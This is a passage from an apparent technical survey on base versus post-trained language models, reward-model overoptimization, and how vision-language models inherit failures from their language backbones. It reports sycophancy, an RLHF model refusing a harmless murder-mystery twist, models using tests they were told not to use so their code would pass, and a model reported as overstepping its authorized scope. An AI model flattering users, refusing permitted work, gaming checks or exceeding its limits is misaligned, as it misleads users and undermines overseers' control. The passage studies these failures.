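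*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) presents URIAL, a method that requires no further training. It puts a general description of an assistant and three example exchanges before the user's request, about 1,000 tokens in all. OpenAI's models scored the responses from 1 to 5. URIAL raised the base version of Llama 2 7B from 2.90 to 4.33, close to the 4.47 of its official RLHF version. With URIAL, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B scored slightly higher than their tuned versions. The researchers had written the examples in the style of ChatGPT, which may have raised URIAL's scores because the judges were also OpenAI models, although people agreed with the automatic comparisons about 88% of the time.

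In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained base models on LIMA's responses with the instructions left blank. This can teach a model what good responses look like in general, but not which response goes with which instruction. They also trained models on a single kind of task, such as writing poems. An automatic judge then compared each model with the same base model after normal instruction tuning, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality.

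| Change to the base model | Win rate, Llama 2 7B | Win rate, OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Training on responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Training on maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Training on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Training on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The model trained on poems used ordinary prose to answer a question about the names of US states. Only the chess model kept doing its training task, outputting chess games for almost every prompt.

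Multiplying Llama 2 7B's probabilities by those of three hand-written rules even gave it a win rate of 24.4% with no training. One rule makes the response more likely to end as it gets longer, another penalizes repeated tokens, and the third raises or lowers the probability of 15 fixed tokens, such as "I" and "should". None of the rules contains information about the user's request.

To explain these results, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a model gives the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a good response to a different instruction. Llama 2 7B did so for 80.4% of pairs before instruction tuning and 77.4% after it. The scores may be well below 100% partly because long responses have low probabilities, so a short irrelevant response can be more probable than a long relevant one. The base model apparently already connects instructions to suitable responses, but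 it gives them less probability than other continuations, such as more instructions.

These findings bear on both conditions of the Codex test. If three crude rules can bring out instruction following, the base model must already have had the ability. And if it can match responses to instructions, it can largely tell what the user is asking for. Pretraining data now often contains instructions with responses, which could explain these findings, but results were similar for OLMo, whose developers didn't intentionally include any.

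### What a few examples don't teach

Concluding that post-training changes only style would be a mistake, because some of the evidence for that view is weaker than it looks. Lin and colleagues took responses by the tuned Llama 2 7B and checked, token by token, what the base model would have written next. The two models had the same first choice at 77.7% of positions, and most of the large differences were in stylistic words such as "However" and "Thank". But at every position the base model was given the tuned model's preceding text. Once a response begins "Thank you for asking! The", an answer is the natural continuation, and the tuned model wrote that opening. Hewitt and colleagues add that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet it could still be very hard to work out which of the other moves to change.

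Some abilities keep improving long after a model has learned the style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that models learned the format of a maths or reasoning task from about 100 examples, but their reasoning kept improving with more, roughly following a power law. Fine-tuning could also help a model use facts that postdate its pretraining data. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly suggests that gains in reasoning are less superficial than changes in tone. LIMA had only 13 training examples about harmful requests, and it responded safely to 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

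The dispute is partly about words. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that neither side had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", and proposes measuring the length of the shortest program needed to get a given performance out of a model. By this measure, post-training makes the program needed for the same strong performance much shorter.

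Fine-tuning can also damage abilities the base model had. Lin and colleagues found that the base Mistral 7B, given the URIAL prompt, correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name to Meta, while the tuned version answered that the name had not changed. The RLHF version of Llama 2 70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

### Optimizing a stand-in for approval

A language model can score well on a reward model without producing responses that people prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how large this gap can get. Because human judgements are expensive, they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels for pairs of responses, then optimized language models against the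 proxies and tracked the gold reward.

They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the best. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the optimized model to the original one, the gold reward follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

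Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The table uses the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

| Responses to choose from | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
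| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons led to higher gold rewards, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must behave differently from simple noise, for example by being worst among the responses it scores highest. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, choosing responses with high proxy scores would still raise the gold score, but only half as fast as the proxy score.

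The KL penalty didn't solve the problem in these experiments. It acted like stopping training early and didn't raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings. Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve it either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold reward.

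More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. If $K$ is large enough, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41%. A larger $K$ brings no further benefit once it exceeds $\log M$, and it risks over-optimization. The proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, which is unrealistic, but the formula also fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well.

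Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both use a reward model as the gold standard, so their experiments measure how far one network departs from another and can't detect errors that the gold model shares with its proxies. Gao et al.'s gold model was itself only a proxy for the preferences of the contractors in the InstructGPT project.

### When people approve of the wrong thing

Even a reward model that predicted approval perfectly would reward some responses that don't serve people, because people sometimes approve of them. InstructGPT sometimes said that a simple question had no single answer, even when the context made one fairly clear. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. The contractors may have rewarded hedging in general, and the reward model learned to do the same.

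Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy, is a more serious example. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic response over a correct one. Collecting more such comparisons would only teach the reward model the same preference more accurately. But RLHF can't be the whole cause, because the model they examined was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

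OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings came from actual users, so in one sense they reflected users' wishes more directly than a contractor's guess would. They still made the model worse, presumably because people often enjoy agreement at the time without wanting an assistant that always agrees.

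Sycophancy usually meets the Codex test for misalignment. A model that answers a neutral question correctly, but gets it wrong after the user mentions a mistaken opinion, was capable of the right answer. The only other condition to show is that the model could tell the user wanted accuracy.

### Tuned models that still overstep

Post-trained models still break explicit instructions. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five models hard programming tasks, sometimes including the tests used to judge their code. Without the tests, the models solved 15.5% to 24.4% of tasks on the first attempt. With the tests, they solved 37.2% to 54.7%, whether or not the prompt forbade using them. The researchers attribute this to pretraining, which rewards a model for using every clue in the context. That's plausible, but tests also clarify what a task requires, and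 a human programmer who had read them would find them hard to ignore.

*Are Aligned Large Language Models Still Misaligned?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) examined models that must meet standards of safety, values and culture at once. Automated checks flagged unacceptable responses, and the overall score combined the share of bad responses caught with the share of good ones passed. On the main set of misaligned examples, two models with general alignment training scored 81% to 82%. Versions with further tuning on only one of the three standards scored 66% to 72%, below two 7-billion-parameter models with no explicit alignment training (about 74%). The narrowly tuned models had more bad responses caught, but also far more good responses wrongly flagged.

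This suggests that optimizing for one standard can make a model worse overall, but the evidence is weak. The score partly measures the automated checks, no person reviewed the results, and the paper gives two very different sizes for its dataset. The experiments also included no leading model, so the results can't answer the title's question for the assistants most people use.

In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Someone who gives an agent a task usually also wants it to leave everything else alone. Training that rewards finished tasks could teach a model to overstep such limits if the reward doesn't account for violations, but a model might also lose track of the limits during a long task. Only the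 learned overstepping would count as clear misalignment under the Codex test, since a model that has lost track of its limits may be unable to tell that it is breaking them.

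## How a vision-language model is built from a language model

Most vision-language models start from a language model that has already been pretrained and often post-trained. Developers attach a part that processes images, then train the combination on images paired with text. Researchers call such a model bootstrapped because it is built from trained parts, and they call the language model inside it the backbone.

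### From a photograph to an answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a vision-language model whose design is simple enough to follow step by step. Suppose a user gives LLaVA a photograph of people packing luggage into a black SUV and asks what type of vehicle it is.

The photograph first goes to the vision encoder, a separate network. LLaVA uses CLIP, which had learned from captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar representations. CLIP cuts the photograph into small square patches, 256 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and turns each one into a vector of 1,024 numbers.

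The connector converts these vectors into ones the backbone can use. The backbone has a vector for each token in its vocabulary, learned from text, and these token vectors differ in length from the encoder's vectors. In LLaVA, the connector is a single matrix $W$, which turns the encoder's output $Z$ into vectors $H = WZ$ of the same length as the token vectors. The vectors in $H$ don't have to match the vector of any token.

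The software then places the image vectors beside the vectors for the question to form one sequence. The backbone continues this sequence as it would any other prompt, generating one token at a time until it completes an answer such as "The image features a black sport utility vehicle".

Training lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid v, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $v$ is the image, $q$ is the question and $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the answer in the training data. Without $v$, this is the ordinary loss for instruction tuning on text. The image is an extra condition on the prediction, and the model doesn't have to predict anything about the image itself.

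### What developers train and what they leave alone

Four early models use essentially this loss but differ in which parts it changes.

| Model | Trained parts | Unchanged parts | Training data with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen (2021) | Vision encoder | Backbone | About 3 million captioned images |
| Flamingo (2022) | Connector and new layers inside the backbone | Vision encoder and the backbone's original layers | 2.1 billion captioned images, 27 million captioned videos, 43 million web pages |
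| BLIP-2 (2023) | Connector | Vision encoder and backbone | 129 million captioned images |
| LLaVA (2023) | Connector, then connector and backbone | Vision encoder | 595,000 captioned images, then 158,000 instruction examples |

In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) trained the image encoder of their system, Frozen, from scratch to work with a language model of 7 billion parameters. The training algorithm worked backwards through the language model to find how the image vectors should change to make the right caption more probable, then adjusted only the encoder. The encoder turned each image into two vectors, which served as a prompt to the unchanged language model.

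Flamingo, by Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), adds new layers between the backbone's original ones to bring in images, rather than placing image vectors beside the text. Its connector condenses each image or video into 64 vectors, and the new layers use these vectors when processing the text, a method called cross-attention. A gate multiplies each new layer's output by $\tanh(\alpha)$. Since $\alpha$ starts at zero, the model behaves exactly like the original language model at the start of training, and images gradually begin to influence it. The largest version has 80 billion parameters, of which training changed about 10 billion.

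Li, Li and colleagues (2023) changed far less in *BLIP-2*. They trained a connector with 188 million parameters that reduces an image to 32 vectors. They trained it first without the backbone, to extract the features most relevant to the accompanying text, and then on the backbone's predictions. BLIP-2 beat Flamingo by 8.7 percentage points on VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs, with 1/54 as many trained parameters.

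Freezing the backbone saves computation and preserves what it learned in pretraining. When Tsimpoukelli and colleagues fine-tuned Frozen's backbone as well, accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 29.5% to 24.0%. Alayrac and colleagues found that fine-tuning the backbone of a small Flamingo model lowered a combined score from 70.7 to 62.7, and they attributed the drop to the backbone losing what it had learned in pretraining. LLaVA's training, however, updates only the matrix $W$ at first and then the backbone too.

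### Qwen3-VL

Current models have the same parts but are trained much more. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models with 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, each with a Qwen3 language model as its backbone. The default vision encoder has about 400 million parameters, less than 0.2% of the largest model. The connector is a small network that merges each block of four neighbouring patches into one vector. Further connectors take features from three earlier levels of the encoder and add them to the first three layers of the backbone.

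| Stage | Parts trained | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting encoder and backbone | Connector | 67 billion |
| Multimodal pretraining | All | About 1 trillion |
| Longer inputs | All | About 1 trillion |
| Very long inputs | All | 100 billion |

From the second stage on, the data includes plain text to preserve the backbone's language ability. Alayrac and colleagues found that mixing in pretraining text worked less well for Flamingo than leaving the backbone unchanged, but more recent developers seem to prefer mixing in text. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses text-only examples, which make up 9.1% of what its models are trained on during fine-tuning.

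Post-training begins with instruction tuning on about 1.2 million examples, a third of them without images. Qwen3-VL's smaller models then learn to imitate stronger ones using only text. Reinforcement learning follows, on tasks with and without images.

A language model's failures could get into a system built like this in three ways: through the backbone's weights (its parameters), the training objective, and the training data.

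### Inheritance through the weights

Frozen processes a text-only prompt exactly as the language model did without the image encoder, so it has all the same failures on text. The same weights process a new kind of input when the prompt includes an image.

Knowledge clearly passes through this channel. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues showed Frozen a picture of an aeroplane and asked who invented it, and it answered the Wright brothers. The captions in its training data replaced proper names with general words such as "person", so the names must have come from text pretraining. Failures also passed through. The researchers needed about five attempts to get each of their published examples, because Frozen kept repeating the prompt or writing text unrelated to the image. They describe both as well-known failures of language models, but a weak encoder could equally cause the unrelated text, so only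 the repetition is good evidence of inheritance.

Alayrac and colleagues say that their models "directly inherit" the weaknesses of language models, and suggest that the language model's priors may play a role in occasional hallucinations. Li and colleagues warn that BLIP-2 inherits risks such as offensive language and social bias because it uses a language model unchanged. Both statements come from discussions of limitations, not from experiments, but they are reasonable given how the models work.

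Models that retrain the backbone inherit its problems to varying degrees. The largest Qwen3-VL model outperforms its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks, so its backbone has changed considerably. But training Qwen3-VL to imitate stronger models on text alone also improved its reasoning about images, which suggests that what a backbone learns from text still transfers. Many backbones are also post-trained before they receive any images. LLaVA's backbone, Vicuna, was already an assistant, so LLaVA could inherit problems from post-training, such as sycophancy, as well as problems from pretraining.

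If a vision-language model inherits a failure from its backbone's weights, the backbone should show a version of that failure on text alone. Replacing the backbone with one that lacks the failure, while keeping the encoder and image data the same, should make the failure rarer.

### Inheritance through the objective

As with text, a perfectly trained model would give each answer the probability it has in the data for that image and question. This would be fine if every image determined the answer and training reached the optimum. Real training doesn't reach the optimum, and using the image reduces the loss more for some questions than for others.

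For example, suppose 90% of the bananas in the training images are yellow and 10% are green, while cars come in four equally common colours. Suppose also that the colour is a single token and is always clear from the image. The best model that ignores the image gives each colour the probability it has in the training data.

| Object | Average loss without using the image | Average loss using the image |
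|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.33 | 0 |
| Car | 1.39 | 0 |

Learning to use the image therefore lowers the loss about four times as much on car questions as on banana questions. For bananas, most of this reduction comes from the few green ones, which a model that hasn't yet learned to use the image will call yellow. Much of a long answer is also predictable without the image. After "The image features a black sport utility", the next word will almost certainly be "vehicle".

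Tsimpoukelli and colleagues call the strength of the backbone a "double-edged sword" for this reason. A version of Frozen trained on blacked-out images still answered 26.2% of VQAv2 questions correctly, only 3.3 percentage points below the normal version's score.

The objective can cause this problem without a backbone. If it is responsible, models trained on images from the start should make similar mistakes, and their wrong answers should be common answers to the same question in the image data. Replacing the backbone then shouldn't help much.

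### Inheritance through the data

Training data for a vision-language model can contain a language model's guesses about images it was never given. In 2023 there were few examples of people giving instructions about images, so Liu and colleagues had a text-only version of GPT-4 write them. For each image, they gave it human-written captions and the coordinates of boxes around objects such as people and suitcases. GPT-4 then wrote 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 examples of complex reasoning, in the tone of an assistant that could see the image.

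The captions for the photograph of the SUV mentioned an underground garage, luggage and a trip, and GPT-4 turned them into a fluent description of three people working together. But captions leave most things out. If a caption describes a family eating dinner at a restaurant, a text-only model might add glasses of water to the table, because restaurant tables usually have them. Training then rewards LLaVA for mentioning the glasses whether or not they are in the photograph.

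Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) report in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* that the procedure occasionally produced examples that don't match the image and are hard to filter out automatically. When they used LLaVA's conversations for reinforcement learning, they kept only the first question of each one so that the prompt wouldn't include earlier hallucinations.

The backbone, Vicuna, learned these errors from GPT-4's guesses in the training examples. A different backbone trained on the same examples should therefore acquire similar errors, and correcting the examples should reduce them even if the backbone stays the same.

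Language models still write much of the data, but they now have more information to work from. For Molmo2, a language model wrote a million question-answer pairs about videos from captions. Another model had generated those captions. It was trained on captions made from people's spoken descriptions, which averaged 924 words per video, so its own captions probably left fewer gaps for the language model to fill. Qwen3-VL's developers used an earlier vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, to rewrite captions from the web. It can see the images, but it can also pass on its own hallucinations. The developers also discarded any maths problem with an image that a text-only Qwen3 model could solve without the image, which makes the remaining problems better for teaching Qwen3-VL to use images.

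### The argument from unequal training scale

Pi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization*, propose an explanation for when the backbone's expectations win. They treat a vision-language model as a mixture of two distributions, one learned from the text corpus and one from training with images. Because the image training is so much smaller, they argue, the text distribution dominates when the image is of poor quality or shows something that image training didn't cover well. They call this an inherited "preference" for text like the pretraining corpus, and compare it to someone who regains their sight but still likes to walk on tactile paving. (Their repair method trains the model to prefer answers that fit the image.)

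To support this, they gave a model a picture of a bear and added more and more noise to the encoder's output. The probability of "bear" fell, while the probabilities of "person", "man", "people" and "woman" rose and eventually exceeded it.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer $y$ given the image $v$ and the question $q$ is

$$p(y \mid v, q) \propto p(y \mid q)\, p(v \mid y, q)$$

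With enough noise, the second factor is about the same for every answer, so only the first affects the choice. Even an ideal model would then choose whatever is most common. So the experiment shows that the model has expectations, but not that it relies on them too much. It also doesn't show where they came from. People appear in many captioned photographs, so the model could have learned to expect them from the image data. Testing the backbone on its own, or counting words in the captions, would help identify the source.

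Sun and colleagues also point to a shortage of image data. LLaVA learned from about 150,000 conversations about images, while the text-only Flan models used over 100 million examples covering 1,800 tasks. Both figures count instruction-tuning data, so the ratio of more than 600 to 1 is not direct evidence about text pretraining. Sun and colleagues think the shortage leads to poor modality alignment, in which case the backbone may never get the information it needs. Pi and colleagues' hypothesis also covers cases where the backbone gets the information but other influences outweigh it.

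A small amount of training can have a large effect, as when InstructGPT's fine-tuning dramatically changed GPT-3's behaviour despite being tiny compared with its pretraining. A defender of the scale argument could reply that the fine-tuning mostly brought out abilities GPT-3 already had, while a backbone has to learn to use images from scratch. I think this is a good reason to expect image training to need more data, but we still don't know how much would be enough.

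The premise is also out of date for the leading open models. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes 85 million pretraining examples and 22 million instruction examples, each about 140 times the corresponding number for LLaVA. Qwen3-VL's four pretraining stages total about 2.2 trillion tokens. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) gives about 1.26 trillion for a model with 11.3 billion parameters, 8.2 billion of them in the backbone. These token totals are in the range of text pretraining, but they overstate the amount of training on images because they include plain text and count image tokens, which the model takes as input but probably doesn't have to predict. Text corpora have grown too, so text may still make up the larger share of a model's total training.

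In 2022, Flamingo was trained on over two billion captioned images, but it still occasionally made guesses that the image didn't support. A shortage of image data therefore can't be the only cause of these guesses, unless the unchanged backbone kept Flamingo from benefiting fully from those images.

If Pi and colleagues are right, mistakes that follow the text distribution should become rarer as image training grows relative to text training, and they should occur mostly on unclear images and on things that image training seldom covered. If models trained on trillions of multimodal tokens often make these mistakes on clear pictures of familiar objects, that would count against the imbalance between text and image training as the main explanation. The mistakes could still be inherited through the weights, because developers now add plain text to the training data to preserve the backbone's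 abilities, and this may also preserve its bias toward what is common in text.

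## When expected words override the image

Before a vision-language model processes an image, the wording of a prompt already makes some answers more probable than others. Bayes' rule gives the point at which such an expectation outweighs the image. For two possible answers, $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{p(a\mid v,q)}{p(b\mid v,q)} = \frac{p(a\mid q)}{p(b\mid q)} \times \frac{p(v\mid a,q)}{p(v\mid b,q)}$$

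where $v$ is the image and $q$ is the text of the prompt. The first ratio on the right compares the answers' linguistic priors, which are the probabilities the model gives them from the text alone. The other ratio is the visual evidence, meaning how much more probable this image would be if $a$ were right than if $b$ were.

Suppose a photograph shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball on a beach, and a model must fill the gap in "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The caption alone makes "volleyball" nine times as probable as "soccer", while the image favours "soccer" by five to one. Combining the two gives odds of 9 to 5 for "volleyball", or a probability of 64% if we ignore all other words. A model that always picks the most probable word will therefore output "volleyball". The table gives the probability of "volleyball" for this and other combinations.

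| Image favours "soccer" by | Text favours "volleyball" 9 to 1 | Text favours "volleyball" 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 64% | 95% |
| 50 to 1 | 15% | 66% |
| 500 to 1 | 2% | 17% |

Following the text isn't a fault when the image is unclear, as in Pi and colleagues' experiment with noise. But a clear photograph should provide overwhelming evidence of what it shows, so a model that still chooses "volleyball" has either extracted too little from the image or given too little weight to what it extracted. Whether the model is misaligned depends on which of these happened, because the Codex test counts a model as misaligned only if it could have given the right answer.

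### Filling a gap in a caption

*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the beach photograph as an example, but the odds above are made up. The researchers gave five vision-language models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, the same 2,839 images and captions, with a word missing from each caption. A completion counted as correct if human reviewers judged that it fit both the image and the caption.

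They measured the strength of the prior with the score

$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{p(\hat{w}\mid q)}{p(\hat{w}\mid q) + p(w^*\mid q)}$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the word that the model predicts without the image and $w^*$ is the correct word. In the beach example the score is 0.9. Fang and colleagues describe the language model as the origin of the bias, but they compute the score from the finished vision-language model with the image left out. That model has also learned from captions, so a high score doesn't show that the expectation came from the backbone.

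Their other measure, cross-modal coverage, is the share of the relevant visual facts that the caption states. For one image, annotators picked out five facts relevant to the missing word, including a woman holding a baby and a marker pen. The caption stated four of them, so its coverage was 0.8.

Fang and colleagues also divided the task into four stages and tested each one separately. They use the stages for diagnosis and don't claim that the network works through them in order.

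| Stage | Prompt for the beach photograph | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the evidence | Is anyone playing soccer? | Yes |
| Identifying relationships | Are the women playing soccer? Are the men playing volleyball? | Yes to both |
| Excluding misleading cues | Are the women playing volleyball? Are the men playing soccer? | No to both |
| Decision | Some women are playing __ on the beach. | Soccer |

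To see where the bias arises, the researchers took captions that a model completed wrongly without the image. They compared the cases where adding the image corrected the mistake with those where the model kept its wrong word. Averaged over four models, accuracy in the corrected cases was higher by 9.8 percentage points on finding the evidence, 10.7 on relationships and 33.7 on misleading cues.

Fang and colleagues conclude that excluding misleading cues is a critical stage. But "Are the women playing volleyball?" is almost the original task again, so a model that fills the gap with "volleyball" will tend to answer yes. The correct answer is also "no" to every misleading question and "yes" to all the others, so a model biased towards "yes" would do badly on the misleading questions whatever the image showed, though this wouldn't by itself explain the difference between the two sets of cases.

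Across all 2,839 items, all five models were less accurate when the prior was stronger. Four were also more accurate when coverage was greater, but coverage made almost no difference in Qwen2.5-VL 7B. These results come from a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a correct answer. If the regression used the unscaled prior score, raising that score from 0.5 to 1 cuts the odds by about 55% in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the weakest effect, and by about 84% in LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B, the strongest.

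Some of this association probably comes from how the score works. When a model guesses the right word without the image, $\hat{w}$ and $w^*$ are the same and the score is exactly 0.5, the bottom of its usual range. Those items are easy because the caption is enough to guess the answer. A regression on only the items where the text-only guess was wrong would be a fairer test.

A stricter comparison includes only the items for which a model answered every question about the image correctly, so in principle it had the evidence it needed. The table gives each model's accuracy on the final completion for these items, with the number of items in brackets.

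| Model | Prior score below 0.99 | Prior score of 0.99 or more | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.3% (58) | 95.6% (135) | −2.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.1% (185) | 92.3% (750) | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.7% (69) | 91.8% (146) | −3.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 97.7% (43) | 89.9% (99) | −7.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 92.6% (54) | 90.5% (116) | −2.1 |

All five differences go in the expected direction, but the groups are small. The largest difference, 7.8 points, is between one error in 43 items and ten in 99. The models are right about 90% of the time or more, even under very strong priors. So when a model answers all the questions about the image correctly, the caption seldom overrides those answers, at least in this task.

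Fang and colleagues then changed the prior while leaving the image alone. They had language models reword captions, and kept the rewordings that weakened the prior without changing the coverage or the model's correct answers about the image. This gave 100 pairs per model, or 500 in all. One original caption was "A girl is smelling a mushroom that a woman is holding up to her __." Changing "up to her" to "in front of her" lowered the prior score of "nose" from 0.998 to 0.148, and the model's answer changed from "nose" to the expected "face". (To be fair to the model, "nose" hardly looks like a mistake.)

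Another pair fits the formula well. A caption about a man in a pool of water on a tarp led a model to write that he was holding up a "tube", when he was holding up a child. Rewording the caption lowered the score for "tube" only from 0.95 to 0.87, yet the answer changed to "child". The text's odds in favour of "tube" had fallen from about 20 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1. If the image favoured "child" by, say, 10 to 1, the formula predicts that the answer would change.

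Fang and colleagues selected the pairs, so they present them as proof that such cases occur, not as an estimate of how often they do. They also acknowledge that rewording changes more than the prior, so the pairs don't show that the prior is the sole cause. In some pairs the new sentence is structured quite differently, which might make the task easier to understand.

### Familiar objects with one detail changed

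POPE, a benchmark from 2023, tests for such errors with yes-or-no questions about whether particular objects are in an image. HallusionBench, from 2024, includes hand-altered images and groups of related questions, which help to separate errors caused by expectations from errors of perception.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* that many earlier tests put a misleading idea into the question. If a test shows a model an image of a cat that is smaller than a mouse and asks "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?", the wording could cause a wrong answer. They therefore asked neutral questions, such as how many legs an animal has, about images in which they had changed one familiar detail.

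Vo and colleagues made 1,392 images in seven domains and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five models first identified unaltered versions of the images and answered the same kind of question about them without error. This check left out the patterned grids, which have no familiar version. On the test images, the models averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers were the ones the researchers had predicted from common knowledge or the surrounding pattern.

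| Domain | Example of a change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | A bird with three legs | 2.1% |
| Logos | A fourth stripe on an Adidas logo | 6.1% |
| Flags | One star too many | 9.3% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing from the starting position | 26.3% |
| Game boards | An extra row | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions | Two circles that really do differ in size | 50.9% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% |

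The figure for illusions is hard to interpret because the questions have only two possible answers and the images include the original illusions. On the altered versions alone, the models scored 23.7%, well below chance. Using that figure would lower the overall average to about 13%.

Several further results point to expectations as a cause. Writing the subject's name above the image, for example "Adidas", lowered average accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. Removing the background raised accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1% and cut wrong answers that matched the expectation from 75.7% to 35.1%. Telling the models to rely only on what was visible raised accuracy by just 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7.

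The patterned grids, however, show that an expectation doesn't have to come from text. Vo and colleagues invented these patterns, so the models couldn't have memorized them. Yet more than half of the wrong answers matched what the surrounding cells suggested. A model trained on images from the start might make the same mistake.

To find out whether the vision encoder had missed the extra legs, Vo and colleagues examined a small LLaVA-OneVision model with a 0.5-billion-parameter backbone. They trained simple classifiers at several points in the network to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones. They did the same for images of four and five rectangles.

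| Where the answer came from | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the vision encoder's output | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Classifier on the connector's output | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Classifier on the backbone's last layer | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, although its last layer still contained the information needed to distinguish them from four-legged ones. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides the evidence with memorized knowledge. The information in the last layer is good evidence against the simplest alternative, that the encoder never captured the extra leg. But the model did poorly on rectangles too, where there was no familiar number to remember, so part of the problem is poor counting. The classifiers were also trained on 5,598 generated images and could have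 picked up traces of how the image generator adds a leg.

An experiment with o4-mini also suggests that the prior is only part of the problem. Vo and colleagues showed the model labelled examples of animals with normal and abnormal numbers of legs, and hinted that the next animal was unusual. The share of responses giving the animal's usual number of legs fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%, and most responses gave another wrong number. The same examples and hint raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 9.5% to 60.8%, so that model could often count the legs correctly once alerted that the number might be unusual.

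Much smaller models that had learned to count by pointing at objects did better. Moondream, with 2 billion parameters, counted the legs correctly on 74% of the animals. The extra legs were visible enough for a small model to count, so the larger models' poor scores must have come from how they had learned to answer.

These results don't settle the dispute over unequal training scale. Pi and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that models will have trouble with things that seldom appeared in their image training. Five-legged dogs are certainly among these, even if the pictures are clear and dogs are familiar.

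The newest models that Vo and colleagues tested were GPT-5 and Grok 4, both from 2025. GPT-5 averaged 30.7% accuracy, with 84.7% on chess questions but only 4.8% on questions about animals. Grok 4 averaged 17.7%. These averages are approximate because each model has identical scores for game boards and patterned grids, which looks like a copying mistake. The leading models of 2026 may do considerably better.

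### Text that contradicts the image

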